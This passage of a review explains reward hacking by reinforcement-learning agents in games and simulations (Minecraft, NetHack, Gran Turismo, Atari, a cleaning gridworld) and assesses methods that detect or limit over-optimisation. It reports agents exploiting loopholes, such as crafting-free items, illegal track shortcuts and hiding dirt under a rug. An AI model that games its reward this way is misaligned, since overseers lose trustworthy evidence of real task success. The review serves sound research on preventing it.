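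Something similar happened in OpenAI's work on Minecraft, which Dharna and colleagues recount. The researchers pretrained a policy on videos of people playing, then rewarded it for obtaining items. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted, and the reward program still counted it. The agent learned this trick and never built the working crafting table it needed for better tools. A policy pretrained only on the first few minutes of human games avoided this failure with the same reward. As with the reworded prompt, changing what guided the agent's exploration kept it from exploiting the loophole, but the loophole was still there.

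Prompt wording mattered less when agents could do well in many ways. The two prompts gave no significant difference when the task was to maximise the NetHack score. Agents found the Oracle much more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than with the 13- and 7-billion-parameter versions. But this test seems to have used the original check, so the larger model may have led agents to hallucinate more rather than get better at finding the Oracle.

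The researchers could also steer the agent by changing the prompt. Compared with a prompt that contained no hints, asking for gold increased the gold collected by 106 per cent, and asking for combat increased kills by 150 per cent. Asking the agent to descend increased the depth it reached by only 17 per cent. Messages about harming a pet were among the lowest rated under the default prompt, but the request for combat greatly raised the rank of a message asking whether to attack the player's little dog. Llama 2 had applied the request to every target, including one that most players would assume was excluded.

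### Reward programs for Gran Turismo

A language model can also write the reward as a computer program. Ma and colleagues tried this in Gran Turismo 7. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the goal "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship" and a description of the data available about the cars and the track, but not the simulator's code.

In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of components such as progress and collisions. A filter kept five, and the researchers trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents in pairs to choose the best one. One of the researchers watched that agent and wrote comments, which GPT-4o used to improve the reward in the next round.

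Some agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. Earlier racing studies had judged sportsmanship by the time a car spent in contact with others, which does not detect a car cutting a corner without touching another car. After observing the shortcuts, Ma and colleagues added a limit on time spent off the course. They set the contact and off-course limits at the worst values from five runs of GT Sophy, and gave last place to any agent that exceeded either limit. The table shows the results of ten runs of each version.

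| Version | Runs within both limits | Runs that finished higher than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 | 3 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 | 1 |
| Ten rewards per round, language-model comments | 3 | 1 |

Human comments made the biggest difference to whether agents obeyed the rules. The person saw each round's chosen agent before GPT-4o revised the reward, but did not rate clips during training as people did in the Atari studies.

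Ma and colleagues examined all 200 reward functions from the version in the first row, and every one penalised both collisions and leaving the track. They don't say which agents took the shortcuts, but the cause was probably not a missing rule. Misweighting would explain the shortcuts if the penalties were too small.

Correct weights are hard to recognise from data. The researchers took reward functions from two poor runs and tuned only the weights until the rewards correlated almost perfectly with the reward from their best run. They then trained new agents on the tuned rewards. In one of the two cases, the new agent finished in better positions but collided more than one would expect from the reference reward. The tuning used laps from a single training run, and a close match on those laps did not guarantee that a new policy would behave the same way.

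GPT-4.1 judged driving fairly well. Its choices agreed with those of people familiar with the game 74 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent agreement among the people themselves. It depended heavily on numerical data from the simulator, and agreement fell to 63 per cent when it had only video. Races lasted 10 to 30 minutes, but it judged only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever was shorter, so an agent that drove badly later on could still win the comparison.

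The filter ranked new reward functions by how well they agreed with GPT-4.1's earlier choices. It probably contributed little, because Ma and colleagues found that this agreement predicted results comfortably better than chance only after about 100 comparisons, and each run collected at most 40.

### Judging Minecraft from pictures

Most games don't describe events in text as NetHack does, so researchers have turned to models that compare images. *VLM-AR3L* tests this on four Minecraft tasks: fighting a spider, milking a cow, shearing a sheep and hunting a cow. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash receives two first-person views and chooses the one that better achieves the goal. It was right on 76 to 82 per cent of 100 test pairs per task. MineCLIP, an older model that scores how well a video matches a written goal, was right on only 39 to 56 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Training it on Minecraft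 videos was evidently not enough to make it accurate on these tasks.

The researchers trained two reward models on Gemini's choices. One scores each image by itself. The other compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier and gives 1 for progress, −1 for a setback and 0 when its prediction is uncertain. The policy receives the average of the two rewards. The table compares the policy's success rate with those of agents trained on three other rewards, including RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses Gemini's choices only to score single images.

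| Task | Both reward models | RL-VLM-F | MineCLIP | Detailed hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 85% | 53% | 11% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 95% | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 70% | 47% | 20% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 52% | 29% | 9% | 58% |

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, a checkpoint being a saved copy of the policy. They show how good a policy became at some point, but would not reveal a later decline from over-optimisation. The samples are also small, with three runs and five test episodes per checkpoint. (The 95 per cent for milking a cow cannot come from 15 episodes, so the paper must have counted something differently there.)

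*VLM-AR3L* reports unstable rewards but no specific exploit. The researchers scored the same expert demonstration with reward models from two points in training, and the rewards for single images differed substantially. The policy was therefore optimising a reward that changed during training. The comparison-based rewards were more consistent when summed over the demonstration.

Scoring single images also fails on a task where the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. Each position can't score higher than the one before it, because after a full lap the starting position would have to score higher than itself. An agent trained on single-image scores does best by staying wherever the score is highest. Comparing two moments avoids this problem, and in the experiment only the agent trained on comparisons learned to go around the ring.

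Comparisons could still leave a loophole, because the reward depends on whether the agent has made progress but not on how much. Suppose an agent improves its position slowly for almost 100 steps, loses all the progress at once, and starts again. In each cycle it would gain 84 points for progress and lose only 16 for the setback, a net gain of 68 points for no overall progress. The paper reports no behaviour of this kind, which would require a task where progress can be lost faster than it is made.

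A simulated robot task is a clearer case of hacking. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model monitored a robot assembling a nut and gave a reward whenever it judged the task complete, which was often too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The researchers discovered this by comparing the predicted reward with the simulator's true reward. The same comparison would not have exposed the NetHack agent, because there the simulator's own success check was wrong.

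## Detecting and preventing over-optimisation

A designer who can't fully trust a reward can test it before training, collect feedback that is more likely to expose its faults, or limit how far the policy optimises it. Researchers have tried most of these ideas in games or small simulated worlds, but seldom in the same game, so their results are hard to compare directly.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

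The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and see how the policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can make a good reward look bad if the learning algorithm fails to maximise it, or a bad reward look good if its mistakes don't matter in that particular environment. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the reward model seems correct. If the game then changes so that A is out of reach, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

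Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between two reward functions, called EPIC, that requires no training. The calculation first removes any potential-based shaping, since that doesn't affect which policy is best. It replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn at random. If someone has added shaping, the potential of $s$ lowers the first term and raises the average by the same amount, so it cancels, and the potential of $s'$ cancels in the same way. The second step takes a sample of moves and finds the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

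The researchers tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent has to get round a wall to a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward, then trained policies on each reward in nine runs. They also trained policies in a second maze with the wall in a different place. They designed one of the rewards, "Mirage", as a trap. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

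| Reward used for training | Distance, random play | Distance, random and expert play | True return, first maze | True return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from an expert's play | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC distance predicted the results well for the learned rewards, even in the second maze. But on moves from random play, Mirage had a smaller distance from the true reward than the reward learned from comparisons did, even though it led to one of the worst policies. Random play rarely reaches the false goal and expert play almost never does. On expert play alone, Mirage's distance fell to 0.00005. EPIC detected the fault only when the sample combined both kinds of play, because the expert's actions got the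 agent round the wall and random actions could then take it to the false goal.

Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on the harm. If $D$ is the distance and $\lVert R\rVert$ the typical size of the true reward, the best policy under the other reward loses at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true return. The factor $K$ reflects how much more often the two best policies make any given move than the sample does. With rewards of size 1, a discount of 0.99 and $K=1$, a distance of 0.017 limits the loss to about 27 points, out of a possible 200. But if a policy spends all its time on a move that makes up one in 1,000 of the sample, $K$ is at least 1,000 and the limit rises to about 27,000 points, which rules out nothing. An exploit in a rarely visited place is exactly this case.

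*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on moves unlike those in its training data, where the reward is inaccurate. In a racing game, for example, EPIC's random pairs of states would include a car that jumps from the start to the finish in one step. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is "sound", so a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. Two rewards could have a small distance because they agree on huge values for moves the game makes impossible, even though they disagree about the moves that actually happen.

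EPIC is quick to compute, and a rough estimate in a simple task took 17 seconds. Its main limitation is that it needs a reference reward, and a designer who had the true reward wouldn't need a proxy. This makes EPIC most useful for benchmarks in which a game's score serves as the true reward. For other cases, Gleave and colleagues suggest training reward models by different techniques and trusting the largest cluster that agrees. That could help with errors peculiar to one technique, but models fitted to clips in which speed and progress always go together may all make the same mistake.

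### Bounds on a policy's return in Atari

If many reward functions fit the labels, a designer can keep a large sample of those functions and estimate how well a policy would do under each. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) did this for five Atari games, starting with 12 mediocre demonstrations of each, ranked by their true scores.

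The researchers first trained a network to learn 64 features that summarise the screen, then froze the features and treated the reward as a weighted sum of them. A sampling program drew 200,000 sets of weights, favouring those that predicted the rankings well under the Bradley-Terry formula. To judge a policy, the researchers ran it, added up each feature over the game, and multiplied the totals by every set of weights, which gave 200,000 predicted returns. Besides the mean, they looked at the 5th percentile, a level that the policy should beat with 95 per cent probability if the model is right.

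The tests covered several partly trained policies and one that did nothing. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the idle policy survives until the emulator stops after almost 100,000 steps. In Breakout, it never releases the ball, so it can't lose. The Breakout tests also included a policy trained on the most likely reward in the sample.

| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | Game score |
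|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Weakest partly trained | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider | Strongest partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Weakest partly trained | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | Strongest partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

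In Beam Rider, the idle policy would have looked best by mean predicted return alone, but its 5th percentile revealed the problem. The two can differ so much because uncertainty about a per-step reward is multiplied by the number of steps. As an invented example, suppose the weight on staying alive averages 0.001 points per step, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 100,000 steps, the predicted return averages 100 points, but its 5th percentile is about −1,545.

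The bound did much worse in Breakout. It ranked the idle policy above the weakest policy that actually played, and it rated the best policy tested as by far the riskiest. Brown and colleagues think this was because the best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings gave no evidence on whether hitting the upper rows of bricks was good. The 5th percentile reflects how unfamiliar a policy is as well as how bad it might be, so it can be low even for excellent play if the demonstrations contained nothing like it.

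The researchers then added one game from each of these two policies to the rankings, placing the high scorer's game above all 12 demonstrations and the idle policy's game below them. The high scorer's 5th percentile rose to 289.1, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5, lower than any other policy's. Two extra rankings were enough because they covered the behaviour in doubt.

Even when the bounds rank policies correctly, a designer can't tell from the ranking alone which policies are acceptable. When the researchers recorded four styles of human driving in Enduro, the bounds ranked them sensibly, with good driving first and ramming other cars last. But the good driver's bound was −113.2, far below the idle Breakout policy's bound of 1.0, so a bound is meaningful only in comparison with those of other policies in the same game.

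Drawing 100,000 sets of weights took about five minutes on a laptop, whereas older Bayesian methods would have needed more than ten hours of training for each set. This speed depends on freezing the features, and if none of the 64 features captures what matters, no choice of weights can express the right reward. The bound may then make an unsafe policy look safe. The researchers also designed the idle policy, so these tests don't show how well the bound detects exploits that emerge from training.

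### Demonstrations

Demonstrations can help against exploits that nobody has foreseen, because they show the agent how to play well. In the 2018 Atari study, Ibarz and colleagues kept the tester's games in the agent's memory throughout training. An extra term in the training loss pushed the estimated value of the tester's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. This encouraged the agent to follow the tester even where the learned reward favoured something else.

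The demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outscored one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, improved performance significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set. The demonstrations took little time to record, since the five games of Montezuma's Revenge amount to about 20 minutes of play, but the tester had to be good at the game.

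The same term held the agent back in Enduro, where the agent easily outplayed the tester. Phasing the term out during training helped in Enduro but lowered the score in Montezuma's Revenge, so no single schedule suited both games.

The study's extra automatic labels, which ranked the tester's clips above the agent's early ones, had mixed effects. In Private Eye, pure imitation did well, and adding comparisons seriously damaged the agent unless these labels were also added. In Breakout, the labels hurt the agent. The tester never used the highest-scoring strategy, which is to tunnel behind the wall of bricks.

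These results are stronger evidence that demonstrations help an agent explore than that they prevent it from exploiting a reward. The agents that learned to nearly grab the key or nearly catch the suspect under a frozen reward model presumably had the same demonstrations. The method is also fragile. When the researchers blacked out the score slightly differently in the tester's recordings than in the agent's own play, the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

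### Asking about imagined behaviour

Online feedback corrects an exploit only after the policy has started to use it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed ReQueST, which shows people imagined behaviour before the agent acts on the reward.

An agent first plays at random without human supervision, and a network learns from this play to predict the result of each action. A search program then uses these predictions to generate four kinds of short play sequences: those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything already labelled. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward models train on the labels, and the cycle repeats. An agent uses the learned reward to plan its actions only after this training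 is finished.

The sequences with the highest predicted reward are the ones meant to catch reward hacking. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, the search should find it, as a policy would, because both seek high predicted reward. The person can then rate the behaviour lower before an agent carries it out.

Reddy and colleagues measured this in a simple navigation task, where the agent had to reach a goal region while avoiding a trap. The agent started near the goal in training but on the far side of the trap in the test. The first high-reward sequences led past the goal into a corner, because the reward model had learned from the starting demonstrations that going further up and to the right was always better. After the simulated user marked the corner as neutral, the next sequences clustered inside the goal. The finished reward model correctly identified every unsafe state, and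 the agent never entered the trap. When the user gave feedback only on real play, the reward models failed to identify the trap at all, and the agents fell into it 75 per cent of the time.

The test was set up to favour learning from imagined sequences. Each one was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, including the trap, which an agent in the training version rarely went near. When Reddy and colleagues evaluated the rewards in the training version instead, ReQueST did no better than feedback on real play, and sometimes worse. Removing the high-reward sequences did not hurt performance in the navigation task, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

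The other test was a car-racing video game seen from above. The simulated user marked a step as good (10 points) if the car drove onto a new patch of road, unsafe (−1) if it left the road, and neutral (0) if it was on road it had already covered. Reddy and colleagues report that ReQueST did at least twice as well as the methods that used real play, mostly because those methods rarely showed the user a car leaving the road. Removing the low-reward sequences hurt performance more than removing any other kind. The results come from three runs, and the researchers did not measure reward hacking in this game.

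ReQueST therefore only partly supports the guess by OpenAI's researchers that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the CoastRunners agent from circling. The labels in the car-racing game would remove the incentive to drive in loops, since driving over the same road twice earns nothing extra. A rater who marked repeated hits on the same targets as neutral could likewise remove the incentive to circle in the lagoon. The two extra rankings in Breakout also show that very little feedback can be enough. In both cases, though, the feedback worked because it covered the right behaviour.

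ReQueST would first have to generate sequences that show the lagoon. A boat steering at random might never have found it, and the network would then have had no examples of three targets reappearing in turn. The sequences would also have to be long enough to show the boat completing a full circle. In the car-racing game they lasted 50 steps and had to start from real situations, because the images were otherwise incomprehensible. Reddy and colleagues name the need for a good predictive model as the method's main practical limitation. The method also shifts some of the danger to data collection, when an agent playing at random may crash.

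### Treating the reward as uncertain

The methods described so far use uncertainty to decide what to check or ask. Others build uncertainty into the agent's choices, so that the agent avoids high rewards that may not be real.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies this idea to hand-written rewards. It treats the designer's formula as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the objective itself. It assumes that the formula leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. Any other reward that would have produced similarly good behaviour there could still be the one the designer wants.

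Suppose a designer writes a reward for progress after looking only at dry tracks, and the next track has an icy shortcut. The dry tracks don't show how the designer values ice, so crossing it could be worth −5, 0 or 5 points. The shortcut also brings 10 points of progress, and the ordinary route brings 8. Averaged over the three possibilities, the shortcut is still worth 10, so an agent that maximises the average takes it. An agent that plans for the worst possibility expects only 5 from the shortcut and takes the ordinary route, so uncertainty about the reward changes the choice here only if the agent is also cautious.

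Inverse reward design would not have helped with CoastRunners. OpenAI chose the score as the reward for that game, so the method would have treated the resulting behaviour as evidence of what OpenAI wanted. It protects against surprises in a new environment, but not against a reward that already fails in the original one. Brown and colleagues add that methods of this kind must repeatedly solve a planning problem while inferring the reward, which limits them to small environments.

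The simplest way to measure uncertainty in a learned reward is to use an ensemble of reward models. The designer can then train the agent on the ensemble's average prediction or its lowest. In the speed-and-progress example, suppose five models put weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on speed, and the rest on progress. Circling at full speed earns 0.5 on average, but its lowest predicted reward is 0.3. Racing with speed and progress both at 0.4 earns 0.4 from all five models. The agent therefore circles if trained on the average prediction but races if trained on the lowest.

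This works only if the models disagree. They all learn from the same clips, and the penalty on large weights pulls them all towards an even split. If all five end up with weights near 0.5, circling scores highest however the designer combines them. Averaging kept the new policies from failing in the walled grid world that McKinney and colleagues studied, but its effect varied across the Atari games that Brown and colleagues used. In Enduro, agents scored 487.7 when trained on the mean of the sampled rewards and 135.0 when trained on the single most likely one, but in Beam Rider agents trained on the most likely reward did slightly better.

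*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* combines two measures of uncertainty, the disagreement among several networks that estimate the return from each action and the disagreement among annotators who rate the same action. The agent gives less weight to a reward when either is high, and the designer sets how strongly each counts. In grid-world tests, the paper reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer reward-hacking incidents than nine other methods. The three annotators were simulated. Several of the nine methods are ordinary learning algorithms that maximise whatever reward they receive, so beating them on this measure is not very hard.

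The approach depends on the explicit assumption that the reward gap is small wherever uncertainty is low. The robot claw that only appeared to hold its object violates this assumption, because every rater watching through the same camera would have agreed that it had succeeded. The CoastRunners lagoon violates it too. An agent that circles there a thousand times gets a thousand examples of the reward for circling, so its networks' estimates of the value of circling would converge. This experience reduces uncertainty about what the reward is without showing whether it is the right one.

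### Staying close to a trusted policy

If people already have a policy they trust to behave acceptably, they can limit how far training moves from it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, formalises this idea. A proxy is correlated with the true reward if the two have a positive correlation $r$ over the situations and actions that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

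Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, restate both the definition and the remedy. Let $\mu$ be the share of time that the new policy spends on each combination of situation and action, with later steps discounted, and let $\mu_0$ be the same for the trusted policy. Training maximises

$$J_{\text{proxy}}-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^{2}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)},\qquad \chi^{2}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)=\sum\frac{\mu^{2}}{\mu_0}-1,$$

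where $J_{\text{proxy}}$ is the average proxy reward per step. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is the standard deviation of the proxy on trusted play times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a weaker correlation means a stronger pull back.

The penalty depends on where the policy spends its time as well as which actions it takes. This matters in cases like the lagoon, where a boat needs only a few unusual turns to reach a place that ordinary racers hardly visit, but then spends the rest of the game there. A policy that spends all its time on something the trusted policy does 1 per cent of the time has a $\chi^2$ of 99.

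Liu and colleagues go a step further by considering every reward that has the required correlation with the proxy. Their algorithm trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Here is an invented example, in which the agent can divide its time in any way it likes:

| Behaviour | Trusted policy's share of time | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing slowly | 50% | 0 | 0 |
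| Racing fast | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Circling | 10% | 2 | 0 |

The trusted policy averages 0.4 points of true reward, and the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.49. Maximising the proxy reward produces a policy that circles all the time and earns no true reward, which counts as hacking by this definition. The worst-case method produces a policy that races fast two-thirds of the time and circles for the rest, which raises the true reward to 0.67.

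The new policy is better than the trusted one, as guaranteed, but it circles more than three times as often. The correlation alone doesn't rule out that the designer likes circling and dislikes fast racing, because a reward of that kind can correlate with the proxy just as well as the intended reward. The algorithm therefore hedges between the two possibilities.

Liu and colleagues report that, across five test environments, their method had better worst-case returns than the earlier penalty and performed more steadily as the correlation varied. The worst-case comparison favours their method because it trains on that measure. The designer also has to choose $r$ without being able to observe the true reward, and setting it too high leaves the policy with too little restraint.

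Neither method guarantees anything about situations that the trusted policy never visits, because a correlation measured on trusted play does not limit the reward elsewhere. The guarantee by Liu and colleagues covers only policies that avoid those situations. This restriction would be ideal for a lagoon that no sensible racer enters, but in Breakout it would exclude tunnelling if the trusted policy played like the tester.

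Quantilisation is a blunter way to limit optimisation. The agent uses proxy reward to rank the actions that a trusted policy might choose, then picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of always picking the highest-ranked one. If the trusted policy takes an action with probability $p$, the agent takes it with probability at most $p/q$. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 human races, the player exploits a bug and gets the highest score. An agent that copies the highest-scoring race always uses the exploit, but one that copies a random race from the top tenth uses it only 1 per cent of the time.

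In exchange for this safety, the agent often chooses something worse than the best legitimate race. The guarantee is much weaker if the agent makes a fresh choice at each step. With $q$ at one-tenth, ten choices in a row could make a harmful sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the trusted policy, which is no protection. Choosing among whole races avoids this problem but requires a large supply of them.

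Early stopping can be used without a trusted policy, but the version that Karwowski and colleagues proved safe requires a bound on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward.

### Ruling out known exploits

If the designer knows how an agent might cheat, they can penalise or forbid that behaviour directly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so it registers a covered patch as clean. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

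Before training anything, Osei wrote two simple policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that always covered the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0 on the true reward, while the one that always delivered it averaged 23.9 and 3.6. This check takes little effort and can be used for any suspected exploit, since it shows whether cheating and honest play get different proxy scores.

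An agent trained on the sensor alone, with some potential-based shaping, covered two patches and delivered nothing. Osei then subtracted 2 points for each patch the agent covered, and 2 points if an episode ended while it was still carrying dirt. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Both agents finished with a sensor reading of 23. This is limited evidence because it comes from one layout and a single final run of each agent.

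The constraint alone was not enough to produce this improvement. Honest delivery takes a long chain of actions that the agent was unlikely to discover, so half of every training batch came from demonstrations of it. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the unconstrained agent.

Osei also proves that, over any episode,

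$$\text{gain on the sensor}=\text{dirt delivered}+\text{number of violations}.$$

If a program enforced a hard limit of $K$ violations, for example by blocking further cheating, the true reward could never fall more than $K$ below the gain on the sensor. The experiment used a penalty instead of a hard limit, so it did not test this guarantee.

The equation also shows that subtracting the violations from the sensor's gain leaves exactly the true reward. The designer therefore needed a program that could detect every covered patch and every undelivered load, and such a program could calculate what the sensor was supposed to measure. The study is literally correct that the agent never received the true reward, but the penalty supplied the missing information.

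The paper describes the final policy as free of both kinds of cheating, and its own numbers contradict this. The constrained agent gained 3 on the sensor and delivered 2, which leaves one violation. As it covered nothing, it must have ended the episode carrying dirt. (The reported figures contain another slip, because gains of 2 and 3 from the same layout can't both end at 23.)

Discounting may have weakened the penalty. The agent earned a point as soon as it picked up dirt, but the penalty for failing to deliver it came only at the end of the episode. At the study's discount of 0.95, a 2-point penalty 14 or more steps away is outweighed by 1 point gained now. The agent's inputs also didn't include a clock, so it couldn't tell when the penalty was due. A constraint can cover the right behaviour but take effect too late to change it, and a bonus for finishing a long boat race can have the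 same problem.

### What each method must be given

All these methods rely on something that the designer trusts more than the reward.

| Method | What the designer must supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward distance (EPIC) | A reference reward and varied play | Exploits in places the sample rarely reaches |
| Bayesian bounds | Ranked demonstrations | Anything that the learned features leave out |
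| Demonstrations in training | A competent player | Play better than the demonstrator's |
| ReQueST | A rater and a model of the game | Behaviour that the model can't predict |
| Inverse reward design | A reward that works where it was designed | Faults already present there |
| Ensembles and discounting | Enough varied labels for errors to show up as disagreement | Errors that all the models or raters share |
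| Penalty for leaving trusted play | A trusted policy and an estimate of the correlation | Good strategies that the trusted policy never uses |
| Quantilisation | A large supply of acceptable play | Harm that is already common in that play |
| Constraints | A list of exploits and a way to detect them | Exploits that are not on the list |

Human raters are the most flexible of these checks because they can judge behaviour that nobody foresaw, but they have to see it and recognise what is wrong. A known constraint is the most reliable check once it is in place, but it is the least useful against unforeseen behaviour. For example, OpenAI had no obvious reason to forbid hitting the same target twice before the CoastRunners agent found the lagoon.

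A trusted policy falls between the two. It needs no list of exploits, and a team that compares its agent with human players could build one from recordings of their play. If those players had simply raced, a penalty for departing from their play would have discouraged the boat from circling in the lagoon before anyone knew about the exploit. The penalty would also have discouraged the boat from taking a faster line than any the players had tried.
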